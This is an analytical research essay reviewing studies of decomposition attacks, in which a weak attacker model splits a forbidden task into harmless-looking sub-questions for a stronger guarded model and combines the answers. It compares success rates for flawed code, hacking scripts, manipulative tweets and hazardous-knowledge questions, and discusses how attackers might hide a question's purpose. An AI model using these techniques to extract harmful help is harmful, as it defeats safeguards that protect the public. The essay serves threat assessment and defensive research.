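*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to call on search engines, code tools and larger models, including GPT-5. The trained model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. GPT-5 scored 21.2% when prompted to coordinate the same tools and models.

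That doesn't show that the small model was better at splitting questions. GPT-5 scored 35.1% with search and code tools but no other models to call. As a coordinator, it kept handing work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, so its main failing was its choice of helper.

Qwen3-8B's own scores are more informative. It scored 4.7% with search and code tools, 30.6% once it could also call larger models, and 37.1% after being trained to coordinate them. Most of the improvement came before that training, from access to the larger models. But the untrained model reached 30.6% largely by deferring to GPT-5, and it could hand over a whole question. An attacker can't do that, so poor splitting would probably hurt an attacker's results more than it hurt Qwen's.

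*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing decomposition, because its 7-billion-parameter coordinator writes an instruction for each step. The coordinator was trained by reinforcement learning on 960 problems, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open-weight models as workers. It averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker.

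They also trained a version with 3 billion parameters. It learned to pick the same workers as the larger version but scored lower on programming problems, which the researchers attributed to less skilful instructions. So the model's base ability still mattered after identical training.

The Conductor also delegated some of the planning. On programming problems, its best strategy was to have Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code. A small model that can get a plan from a large one doesn't need to be a good planner. An attacker is much less able to do this, because a request for a plan can reveal the goal.

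Some coordinators don't split tasks into parts. The one in *TRINITY* (2025) only assigns models to roles, yet it set a record on a programming benchmark with fewer than 20,000 trained parameters on top of a small language model. A small coordinator's high score may therefore reflect good choices among models rather than skill at decomposition.

### A limit for untrained attackers

If decomposition is this easy to teach, a lack of skill at it could explain why untrained attackers fail, but it may not limit attacks for long. An ordinary small model may well produce bad sub-questions when prompted, but fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model could remove much of that weakness, at least for questions like those above. Defenders shouldn't rely on small models staying bad at decomposition.

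Like the earlier prompting experiments, though, these did not account for how suspicious a sub-question looks, so they show only that coverage is easy to learn. In a more direct test, researchers trained a decomposer on harmless data and then used it in attacks.

One possible objection is that bad splits may do more harm as targets improve. Wu and colleagues drew this conclusion from their main experiment, where replacing GPT-3.5 with Vicuna as decomposer usually hurt performance more when the solver was GPT-3.5 than when it was Vicuna. But another of their tests, which included GPT-4 as a solver, gave a less clear result. The table shows how many points each solver lost when the decomposer was untrained Vicuna instead of GPT-3.5.

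| Solver | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | −1.5 (a gain) | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | −1.8 (a gain) |

The loss was largest for the middle solver, but these figures are noisy. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions, and the main experiment put the loss for GPT-3.5 at 2.2 points instead of 9.0. Still, a natural explanation for the pattern is that a weak solver fails even with good sub-questions, while a strong one can ignore bad ones because it has the original question and can make its own plan.

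The target of an attack doesn't have the original question, so it can't use it to make up for a bad plan. Bad splitting should therefore hurt attacks more and more as targets improve. DaSLaM's results on AQuA fit this, even though its solvers did see the question. The same trained decomposer added 4.3 points over chain-of-thought prompting for a 13-billion-parameter solver, 6.8 for one with 33 billion and 12.9 for text-davinci-003. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems with separate planner and executor models, pairs with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner succeeded on only about 30% of tasks, and replacing the executor with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't help.

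SEARCH-R is weak evidence against the trend. Its trained decomposer added 8.4 points when Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions and only 2.5 when GPT-4o-mini did, but the untrained decomposers in that comparison may also have differed in strength.

An unskilled attacker probably wastes more of what a target could provide when the target is more capable. This makes decomposition skill more valuable, but not harder to learn. In the test with GPT-4 as solver, the distilled 13-billion-parameter decomposer gave the best scores of the three decomposers, 91.5 on GSM8K and 81.0 on DROP.

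### When the plan itself needs expertise

The stronger objection is that the wording of the questions in these tests shows how to split them, as with a question about the wife of a film's producer or one about the longest bridge. Expert tasks often lack such clues, so splitting them can require knowledge of the subject. A film-quiz player who doesn't know that Oscar ceremonies honour films from the year before won't think to ask for ceremony dates, however much practice they've had at splitting questions.

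DaSLaM's results are slight evidence of this. DaSLaM added 11.7 points over chain-of-thought prompting in pre-algebra but only 5.0 in probability and combinatorics and 4.2 in calculus, which Juneja and colleagues say require more implicit knowledge.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, measured the importance of planning in five fields by testing every pairing of four models as planner and executor. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. With two roles, the planner's share is

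$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(S,W) - a(W,W)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(S,S) - a(W,S)\big]$$

where $a(p,e)$ is the team's accuracy with planner $p$ and executor $e$, and $S$ and $W$ are a strong and a weak model. This is the average benefit of upgrading the planner, first with a weak executor and then with a strong one.

On clinical tasks, where the system has to work out which patient information to gather, the planner accounted for 29.0 points and the executor for 3.0. In other fields the executor mattered more. The clinical result suggests that planning can be the main limit when it requires professional knowledge, and that training on a few hundred examples of split trivia questions wouldn't remove that limit. But the experiment can't separate medical knowledge from planning skill, because the strong and weak models differed in both. It also didn't test whether training would have helped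 the weak planner.

General ability doesn't reliably predict planning ability either. In *Memento* (2025), a system with OpenAI's o3 as executor solved 70.9% of tasks when GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and 63.0% when o3 did, although o3 is the stronger reasoner. As planner, o3 often answered the question directly or wrote long plans that misled the executor.

Training does seem to help with software repair, which is an expert task. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) collected 576 runs in which a model planned a repair, carried it out and passed the tests. A model fine-tuned on a small set of such runs in one coding tool also improved in tools it hadn't trained with. The training covered execution as well as planning, so better planning may not account for all of the gain. Still, 576 examples is a small number for a task that takes professional skill.

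These runs had an automatic check on the result, which many expert tasks lack. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to judge a division without one. In the study, people repaired faulty programs that had been divided into parts. When people judged intuitively which of two divisions would be more helpful, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 reached 62.5% after reading records of earlier repairs, and GPT-4 did better. Divisions based on those records raised the share of programs that non-experts fully repaired from 30.0% to 63.3%, slightly above the share that unaided experts repaired.

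The main difficulty in teaching expert decomposition may be finding out which splits worked. This is easier for maths problems, which have answer keys, and for software, which has tests. Where results can only be checked by slow or costly experiments, attackers would have far less to learn from, and poor planning could limit them for much longer.

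## Do decomposition attacks succeed more often with a stronger attacker model?

Stronger attacker models often have higher success rates, but not consistently. In published experiments, a larger attacker model has sometimes had ten times the success rate of a smaller one and sometimes done clearly worse. Some of this variation comes from how readily the attacker model complied with the task, which has little to do with its skill. The experiments also rarely separate planning the sub-questions from combining the answers, so when a stronger attacker model succeeds more often, better sub-questions may not be the reason.

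### One plan, five attacker models

Jones and colleagues produced the first evidence on this question in 2024. They wanted to show that someone could misuse two models together even if neither was dangerous alone, so they tested many pairs. The targets were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, listed from weakest to strongest. The five attacker models, all open-weight, were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and its larger Mixtral 8x7B.

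In their first experiment, the researchers tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They fixed the plan in advance, so the attacker model acted only as the composer. The target wrote an ordinary, secure program, and the attacker model then edited it to add the flaw. The experiment covered 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases.

Each attacker model also worked without a target, first writing the flawed program in one go and then doing both steps of the plan itself. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column shows how often the attacker model refused to make the edit when Opus was the target.

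| Attacker model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus | Refused, with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

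The Claude models almost always refused to write or add the flaw. Alone, Sonnet and Opus never succeeded, and Haiku managed 3% at best.

All five attacker models had the same good plan, but their success rates against Opus ranged from 4.0% to 49.7%. Changing the target mattered much less, as no attacker model's success rate varied by more than 10 points across the three Claude models. The composer therefore accounted for most of the variation in this experiment, and planning accounted for none of it.

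The models also differed in how often they refused. Llama 2 13B did worse than the 7B model, and Jones and colleagues suggest this is because it refused 84% of the edits, while the 7B model refused 45%. Dividing each success rate by the share of cases the model didn't refuse gives about 18% for the 7B model, 25% for the 13B model and 43% for the 70B model, so the adjusted rate rises with size. These adjusted figures are rough. The 13B model attempted only about 49 of the 300 cases, which may have been easier than average, and Jones and colleagues counted any output that didn't begin like a program as a refusal.

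A lower refusal rate doesn't explain the 70B model's success, though. The model refused 46% of the time when asked for the flawed program in one step and only 3% when it first wrote a secure program itself and then edited it, but it still succeeded only 3.3% of the time that way. When it edited a program from Opus instead, it refused about as rarely and succeeded 42.7% of the time. On its own, it had lacked the target's ability to write a good program.

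The other reversal is harder to explain. Mixtral is larger than Mistral 7B, did equally well alone and never refused, but succeeded much less often with Opus. With Haiku, it did no better than it had alone. The 18-point gap between Mixtral and Mistral 7B with Opus is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the paper does not explain it.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Mistral 7B had the highest success rate with Opus, but Llama 2 70B had the highest uplift over its own one-step attempts, at 40.7 points, compared with 25.4 for Mistral 7B and only 6.0 for Mixtral. Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises with the quality of the weak model, and count Mistral 7B among the more capable ones. This is reasonable because parameter count is a poor guide to ability across model families, but Mixtral's results remain an exception.

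### When the attacker model also makes the plan

The second experiment used 130 hacking tasks, each requiring a single script. This time the attacker model did the planning. It wrote three harmless tasks related to the forbidden one, the target solved them, and the attacker model then attempted the forbidden task using those solutions as references.

This takes less strict planning than the film quiz, because the related tasks don't have to cover the whole original task. The attacker model has to think of examples it can learn from, then apply what it learns.

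The researchers left out Llama 2, because the target's solutions wouldn't fit into its prompt. They also tried the Claude models as attackers.

| Attacker model | Alone, one step | Alone, with its own related tasks | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 |

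With Opus as the target, Mixtral succeeded four times as often as Mistral 7B, but it was already almost five times as successful alone. Consulting Opus roughly doubled both models' success rates. Mixtral gained more percentage points (10.7 against 3.1), but Mistral 7B's gain amounts to only four extra tasks out of 130, so it's hard to say how much the gains differ.

Mistral 7B did better than Mixtral when a human had made the plan, and Mixtral did better when the models planned for themselves. The second experiment also changed the kind of task, so this reversal doesn't establish that Mixtral was the better planner or that planning matters. Without help, the two models did equally well on the programming tasks, but Mixtral did much better on the scripts. It would probably have done better in the second experiment even if a human had written the related tasks.

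The first experiment varied the ability to combine while holding the plan fixed, and the second varied planning and combining together, so neither isolates planning. The researchers could have isolated it by giving Mistral 7B Mixtral's related tasks with the target's solutions, and vice versa. The difference between Mistral 7B's results with its own related tasks and with Mixtral's would then have been due to planning.

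The combined measure can be misleading for the Claude models. Sonnet and Opus were the most capable models in the study, but as attackers they never succeeded more than 1.5% of the time, because they refused nearly everything. Haiku refused 52% of the tasks even when given Opus's solutions, which held its success rate to 13.1%. It succeeded on about 27% of the tasks it did attempt, slightly more than Mixtral's 22%. Haiku may have attempted easier tasks, and its refusals lowered its overall rate, so neither rate establishes which of the two models was more skilled.

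Jones and colleagues ran two further experiments with only one attacker model each, so they don't test whether a stronger attacker would do better. In one, Mistral 7B had to write tweets that would lower a particular person's opinion of a politician, with GPT-4 simulating the person's reaction. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time in one step, 68.0% after working through related tasks by itself, and 71.7% when Opus solved the related tasks. When the tweets had to work on two people at once, the figures were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%.

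Most of the first gain therefore came from Mistral 7B's own preparation. The target added fewer than four points on the single-person task, but a comparison with the one-step baseline alone would have attributed about 24 points to it. On the programming tasks, the same kind of preparation lowered Mistral 7B's success from 24.3% to 17.0%.

The last experiment combined two image models to produce explicit pictures of adults. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 generated an ordinary scene and the weaker Stable Diffusion edited it. The success rates on three sets of prompts were 14%, 30% and 54%, compared with a best result of 12% without DALL-E 3.

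### AI-written tasks and an AI judge

GPT-4 read the code to decide whether each program worked and contained the flaw, and whether each script did its job. The programming experiment alone produced 12,000 outputs, which would have been very expensive for security experts to check, and the researchers admit that some of them struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help.

They argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and pairs about equally. This seems right for the main finding that pairs outperform single models, especially when the jump is as large as 3% to 43%. They also got the same result with images, which they judged themselves without knowing how each one had been made. The argument is less reassuring for comparisons between attacker models, where the differences are smaller and each model may have its own style of code. For example, a judge that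 can't run a program might score one higher for tidier comments. This kind of error probably couldn't account for a difference of 18 points, but it might account for one of 3 points.

Claude 3 Opus wrote both sets of tasks and was also one of the targets. It may have written tasks it was good at, which would exaggerate its advantage over Haiku and Sonnet. This bias would affect every attacker model paired with Opus, so it shouldn't change the attackers' ranking much. The researchers also noticed slightly less variety in the tasks than they would expect from human writers, so the results may generalize less well to other hacking tasks than one would expect from 130 examples.

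### Measuring what the attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues scored attacks by "impermissible information leakage" rather than success rate. Their formula measures how much an attack raises the probability that the attacker model assigns to the correct answer.

Suppose a quiz player faces a question with four options and has no idea which is right, so the player's belief in the correct one is 0.25. After a few questions to the assistant, it is 0.60. The leakage is

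$$0.60 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.25} \approx 0.53 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the player had become certain, the leakage would have been 1.39 nats, the most that someone who starts from an even guess can gain.

The measure depends heavily on where the attacker starts. An attacker who begins at 0.40 and also reaches 0.60 scores only 0.24 nats. That is reasonable for measuring what the assistant contributed, but a better-informed attacker can end up equally close to the answer and score less.

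The score also gives more weight to a rise in belief than to an equal fall. A player whose belief in the correct answer falls from 0.60 to 0.25 scores −0.22 nats. If the player's belief rises from 0.25 to 0.60 on another question, the average score across the two is about 0.15 nats, although the average belief in the correct answers hasn't changed. An attacker model whose beliefs change a lot can therefore score higher than a steadier one that learns just as much.

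Glukhov and colleagues first tested two attacker models against one target, Llama-3.1-70B, in October 2024. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry multiple-choice questions that a safety filter had flagged, taken from a dataset that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each decomposition attack consisted of two rounds of three sub-questions. They compared these attacks with PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which the attacker model repeatedly rewrites a single prompt. The table gives the average leakage in nats, with standard errors.

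| Method | Attacker model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| Decomposition | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

For an attacker that started from an even guess, Mistral 7B's result in biology would correspond to a final belief of about 0.81, and Llama-3.1-8B's to about 0.63. In chemistry, the figures would be 0.58 and 0.52. Llama-3.1-8B is newer and slightly larger, so this is another case where the model one might expect to be stronger did worse.

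The gap may be partly chance. If the averages are independent, it is about 1.5 standard errors in biology and 0.9 in chemistry, normally too small to count as a clear difference. Mistral 7B also led with PAIR, which involves no decomposition, so its advantage may have come from something other than writing better sub-questions, such as making better use of the replies or changing its answer more readily.

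The final version of the paper, published in 2025, describes a larger experiment. Glukhov and colleagues used 744 questions, including new ones about cybersecurity, and tested three attacker models against four targets. The third attacker was Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters and is bigger than Mistral 7B. They report significant differences between the attackers, with Mistral 7B generally the most effective.

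The researchers warn against reading much into this result, because the models had different abilities and different starting beliefs. They also skipped questions on which the attacker model was already almost certain of an answer, so each attacker faced a different selection of questions. An overconfident model would have skipped more questions, including some on which it was wrong and had a lot to learn.

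Their examination of failed attacks is more informative about planning. They blame many failures largely on poor sub-questions, which they say often left out context the target needed. In the film quiz, this would be like asking when "this director" was born without naming Spielberg, which even a very knowledgeable target couldn't answer. But the researchers don't report how many attacks failed this way, or whether one attacker model made the mistake more often than another.

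### Does the attacker model's own safety training explain the difference?

Glukhov and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as safety-aligned and Mistral 7B as not. Safety training could weaken an attacker model by making it refuse to split a harmful question, write sub-questions too cautious to be useful, or avoid settling on a harmful answer.

Some evidence suggests that Llama wrote more cautious sub-questions than Mistral 7B. Safety filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per attack in biology when Mistral 7B wrote the sub-questions and 0.03 when Llama did. In chemistry, the averages were 0.30 and 0.11. Llama also got less information from the replies, which again shows the conflict between keeping sub-questions innocuous and covering what the attacker needs to know. The filters withheld the reply to any exchange they flagged, but with at most six exchanges per attack, Mistral 7B lost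 few replies by asking bolder questions.

Refusal at the last step was probably less of a problem for Glukhov's team than for Jones and colleagues, whose attacker models had to write a complete harmful program, which Llama 2 often refused to do. Glukhov's team instead inferred the attacker model's belief from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, so the model didn't have to write an answer. Safety training could still shift those probabilities, but a refusal wouldn't cause a correct belief to be counted as a failure.

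Safety training is a less convincing explanation for Mistral-Nemo's results. *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) put 520 harmful requests directly to several models as a baseline for its own attack. Mistral-Nemo gave a harmful answer to 26% of them and Mistral 7B to 18%. Nemo therefore seems at least as likely as Mistral 7B to comply with harmful requests, yet it was generally the less effective attacker. The two studies may not have used the same version of Mistral 7B, so this is only suggestive.

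The cleanest test would compare a model's attacks with those of a version whose refusals have been removed. Liao and colleagues used such a version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as their attacker, and Kothamasu and colleagues used a similarly modified Llama-3.1-8B to check the difficulty of their tasks. The modified Llama refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none either. Removing refusals doesn't add missing ability, so any improvement in a model's attacks would show how much safety training had limited it. None of these studies compared the two versions as attackers.

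Glukhov and colleagues think that an ideal attacker model would have little safety training, follow instructions well and be especially good at reasoning. They expect open models to get better at decomposing questions and so to extract much more from capable targets. Their experiments are consistent with this but provide little support for it, because the three attacker models differed in all of these respects at once.

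### Later experiments mostly vary the target

Later researchers have usually kept the attacker fixed, as Liao and colleagues did, because they wanted to know which guarded models are vulnerable. Kothamasu and colleagues had GPT-4o split every task and tested seven AI agents as targets. They didn't need a separate composer because each step changed the same files, databases and accounts.

With this single decomposer, success ranged from 32.0% to 68.3% depending on the target agent. The most capable targets, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer of the harmful tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a result the researchers attribute to overthinking. The choice of target can therefore matter a great deal, although it made little difference in Jones and colleagues' programming experiment.

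In Srivastav and Zhang's attack, one model splits the request, answers the sub-questions and combines the answers, so changing the model changes both the attacker and the target. The success rate ranged from 77.5% for Vicuna-7B to 95.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral 7B reached 94.6%, and the larger Mistral-Nemo reached 92.7%.

We can't tell from these numbers whether a better attacker extracts more from a given target. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done best because it split the requests well, complied with more of the sub-questions or wrote better final answers. Most of the scores are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a stronger model to do better. The requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark that Brown and colleagues consider too easy to challenge current open-weight models. On easy tasks, a decomposition attack mainly tests whether a model will cooperate, since the model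 can already produce the answer.

The strongest claim that planning matters comes from work on a related kind of attack. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) varied the planner and the executor separately against three targets, and concluded that the planner's reasoning ability was the main determinant of success. But in that attack, the goal is to persuade the target to give a forbidden answer over several turns. The planner has to be persuasive as well as thorough, and nobody has to assemble the answer from harmless pieces. Strong reasoning might help just as much with decomposing a task, but this experiment didn't test that.

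Brown and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they retrained only the decomposer and then repeated the attack on the same targets.

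## Must the attacker be as capable as its target?

An attacker model largely needs to be as capable as its target for ordinary jailbreaks, but probably not for decomposition attacks, since small models have succeeded at these with the help of much stronger targets. Some minimum ability still seems necessary. If decomposition attacks also required an attacker as capable as its target, developers could expect today's attackers to fall behind as guarded models improve.

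### Results from more than 600 pairs of models

The rule for jailbreaks comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), whose revised version covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to physics. They retrained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing and used them as attackers, so an attacker's own safety training couldn't distort the results as it did for Jones and colleagues. The targets were the original versions of these 22 models, plus several closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

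Each attacker tried to get its target to answer 50 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers used four attack methods, including PAIR, all of which rely on persuading the target or steering the conversation. An attack counted as successful if a separate judge model found a harmful answer in any of the target's replies. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

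An attacker's average success rose roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. In the first version of the study, which used two of the four methods, the rank correlation was above 0.84, where 1 would mean that the higher-scoring attacker always did better. For PAIR alone, on a smaller set of pairs, it was 0.67. Some of the correlation may have little to do with attacking skill, because an attempt also counted as a failure if the attacker didn't follow the required template, and weak models presumably failed to follow it more often.

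Targets became harder to attack as their own scores rose. Attack success fell gradually up to a target score of about 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and steeply above it.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues combine the two trends in a single measure, the capability gap:

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

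Here $a$ and $t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative gap means the target is more capable. Logits stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than three times as much as a rise from 0.60 to 0.65.

Suppose the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.80. Their logits are $\ln(0.62/0.38) \approx 0.49$ and $\ln(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$, so the gap is about −0.90.

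For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate $s$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = k\delta + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how quickly success changes with the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. For a typical target, $k$ is 1.73 and $b$ is about 1.37. The paper lists −0.79 as the line's second parameter, which agrees with the fits for individual targets only if it is the gap at which half the requests succeed, making $b$ equal to 1.73 × 0.79. In the example, $\operatorname{logit}(s)$ is about −0.19, or a success rate of 45%. The table shows results for the same attacker against other targets.

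| Target's score | Gap for an attacker at 0.62 | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | 45% |
| 0.90 | −1.71 | 17% |
| 0.95 | −2.45 | 5% |

These fits are better evidence about attackers than about targets, because each line compares many attackers against a single target. Across targets, success does not always fall as the target's score rises. By the fitted lines, an attacker with a score of 0.62 succeeds on about 76% of requests against Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 0.17, and on about 85% against Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 0.59. The steep fall in success beyond 0.62 depends on closed commercial models, the only targets clearly more capable than every attacker. Their developers may also have given them better safety training, which could explain part of the fall.

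The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B resisted far more capable attackers, which shows how much safety training can matter. By its fitted line, Llama 2 7B, which scored only 0.21, would comply with about 12% of requests from the attacker that scored 0.62. Panfilov and colleagues left these four models out of the general trend. They suggest that Llama 2 refused too readily, sometimes rejecting harmless requests, and that Meta had trained Llama 3 8B against attacks. Later Llama models fit the trend. A target as cautious as Llama 2 might also hinder decomposition, but it would do so by refusing innocent questions, including when ordinary users ask them.

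### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues use the typical line to predict how well human red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) will do against future models. They assume that a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and that this score would stay fixed while models improve. By the formula above, this person would succeed on about 80% of requests against an equally capable model, 51% against one that scores 0.95 and 17% against one that scores 0.98. Any other attacker of fixed ability would also succeed less often as targets improved.

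The forecast depends heavily on how the gap is defined. The researchers tried four definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the data marginally better than the difference in logits (average $R^2$ of 0.66 against 0.64). They chose the logit difference because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models to test. The choice makes little difference for the models in the study. With the log ratio, however, a human scoring 0.898 could trail even a perfect model by at most $\ln(1/0.898) \approx 0.11$, whereas an attacker at 0.62 trails a target at 0.80 by 0.25. The log ratio would therefore predict only a small decline for humans.

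The study also had no human attackers. The researchers acknowledge that people can learn from one successful attack and reuse the idea on a different request, and that four automated methods don't cover everything a person might try. They also found that better attack methods work across larger capability gaps, so new methods could delay the decline.

A more important limitation for decomposition is that MMLU-Pro measures general knowledge and reasoning, so it could miss a large improvement from training a model specifically to attack. Panfilov and colleagues raise this possibility but note that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones. More recently, *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that an attacker trained through self-play succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of attempts against the defending model, which suggests that such training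 can help a lot. That was a different kind of attack, and the two attackers may also have differed in general ability. Still, small models have learned to split ordinary questions about as well as much larger ones, so a decomposer's benchmark score may be a poor guide to its skill.

### Does the rule extend to decomposition?

In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, the target itself had to write the harmful answer, so the attacker had to get past the target's judgment. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with scores on the science and engineering parts, and the researchers suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. In a decomposition attack, the attacker doesn't need to persuade the target if each sub-question is acceptable on its own. The attacker does need to understand the task well enough to divide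 it up and use the answers.

Even so, a similar rule could apply for two reasons. Planning and synthesis are general abilities, so a more capable attacker should usually be better at both. A more capable target may also be better at working out what a sub-question is for. That might help explain why the most capable targets did worse than some smaller ones in Kothamasu and colleagues' tests, though the researchers attributed this to overthinking.

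How much a clever target can infer depends on the question. In the film quiz, even a clever assistant has no reason to be suspicious if it sees only a question about Steven Spielberg's birth year. If the player asks which film won Best Picture at the 1946 ceremony, a clever assistant might notice that a famous director was born that year and guess that this is the last step of a prize question. The player could hide the purpose by asking for a table of all the winners from the 1940s, but would then have to find the right entry. A more perceptive target may therefore push attackers towards broader questions, which leave more work for the composer.

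Refusal rates somewhat support the idea that larger targets are more perceptive. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, Gemma models fully or partly refused about 5% of the sub-questions at 1 billion parameters and 14% at 27 billion. Qwen models refused about 1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 5% at 32 billion, again counting partial refusals. GPT-5.2 fully or partly refused 21%, the highest share of the eight targets.

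Larger targets refused more often, but their answers still tended to give more useful results, which outweighed the extra refusals. GPT-5.2 remained competitive because most of its refusals were partial and could leave the composer with useful fragments. The attacker model was more capable than the smallest targets and much less capable than GPT-5.2, so if the gap rule applied, the attack should have become less effective as the targets improved.

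This is probably the best evidence against extending the rule, but it has weaknesses. The judges were language models that picked the more useful of two results, and some agreed poorly with one another. The more useful result may still not be good enough to complete the harmful task. The models also differed in training as well as size.

A target's ability can help the attacker even in some ordinary jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a capability threshold for attacks that require the target to decode a transformed request. A model below the threshold can't interpret the request and responds harmlessly, while a model above it understands the request and may comply unless its safety training covers that kind of request. Decomposition has a similar threshold, because a target that can't answer the sub-questions is useless to the attacker.

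Jones and colleagues argued in 2024 that combining models could keep working after jailbreaking became "expensive or impossible". They write that human attackers have roughly fixed abilities, so jailbreaks may eventually stop working for them. But combining models doesn't require a guarded model to break its rules, so making that model more resistant to persuasion wouldn't prevent these attacks.

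This argument is convincing for tasks that divide into acceptable pieces and an easy remainder. It's weaker when the difficult piece is itself suspicious, because the attacker then still has to get past the target's judgment. Jones and colleagues also didn't try hard to jailbreak their targets, and they accept that better jailbreaks might have beaten their method on some tasks. Their results therefore show that combining models works, but not that it will keep working after jailbreaking stops.

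### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would pair several attackers with several targets on the same tasks, using decomposition in one set of runs and an ordinary jailbreak in another. The researchers could then estimate separate effects for the two models:

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = \alpha \operatorname{logit}(a) - \beta \operatorname{logit}(t) + c$$

The gap rule requires $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be equal and positive. $\beta$ would be zero if the target's ability made no difference, and negative if better sub-answers outweighed the extra refusals.

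As in other tests of uplift, every task would have to be too hard for any attacker to do alone but feasible for every target. Choosing targets with similar safety training from one model family would also help, as would recording refusals separately from success.

Russinovich and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2026, with four attacker models and two targets, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used security puzzles from CyBench and flaws in real software from BountyBench. The table shows how many tasks each attacker completed with the target's help in up to three attempts, counting only tasks that met the researchers' baseline.

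| Attacker model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The attacker's ability clearly mattered. The larger Gemma model completed a much higher share of its CyBench tasks than the smaller one, even though the smaller model's tasks were probably easier, since they included some that the larger model could do alone.

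The choice of target mattered less. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly, and Opus 4.8 solved 25. Yet on the tasks that were eligible with both targets, several attackers did about equally well with either, and Muse Glimmer completed the same six tasks with each. That suggests a $\beta$ near zero, but the comparison leaves out any task that only one target could solve, where a stronger target would help most. Two targets are also too few to establish a trend.

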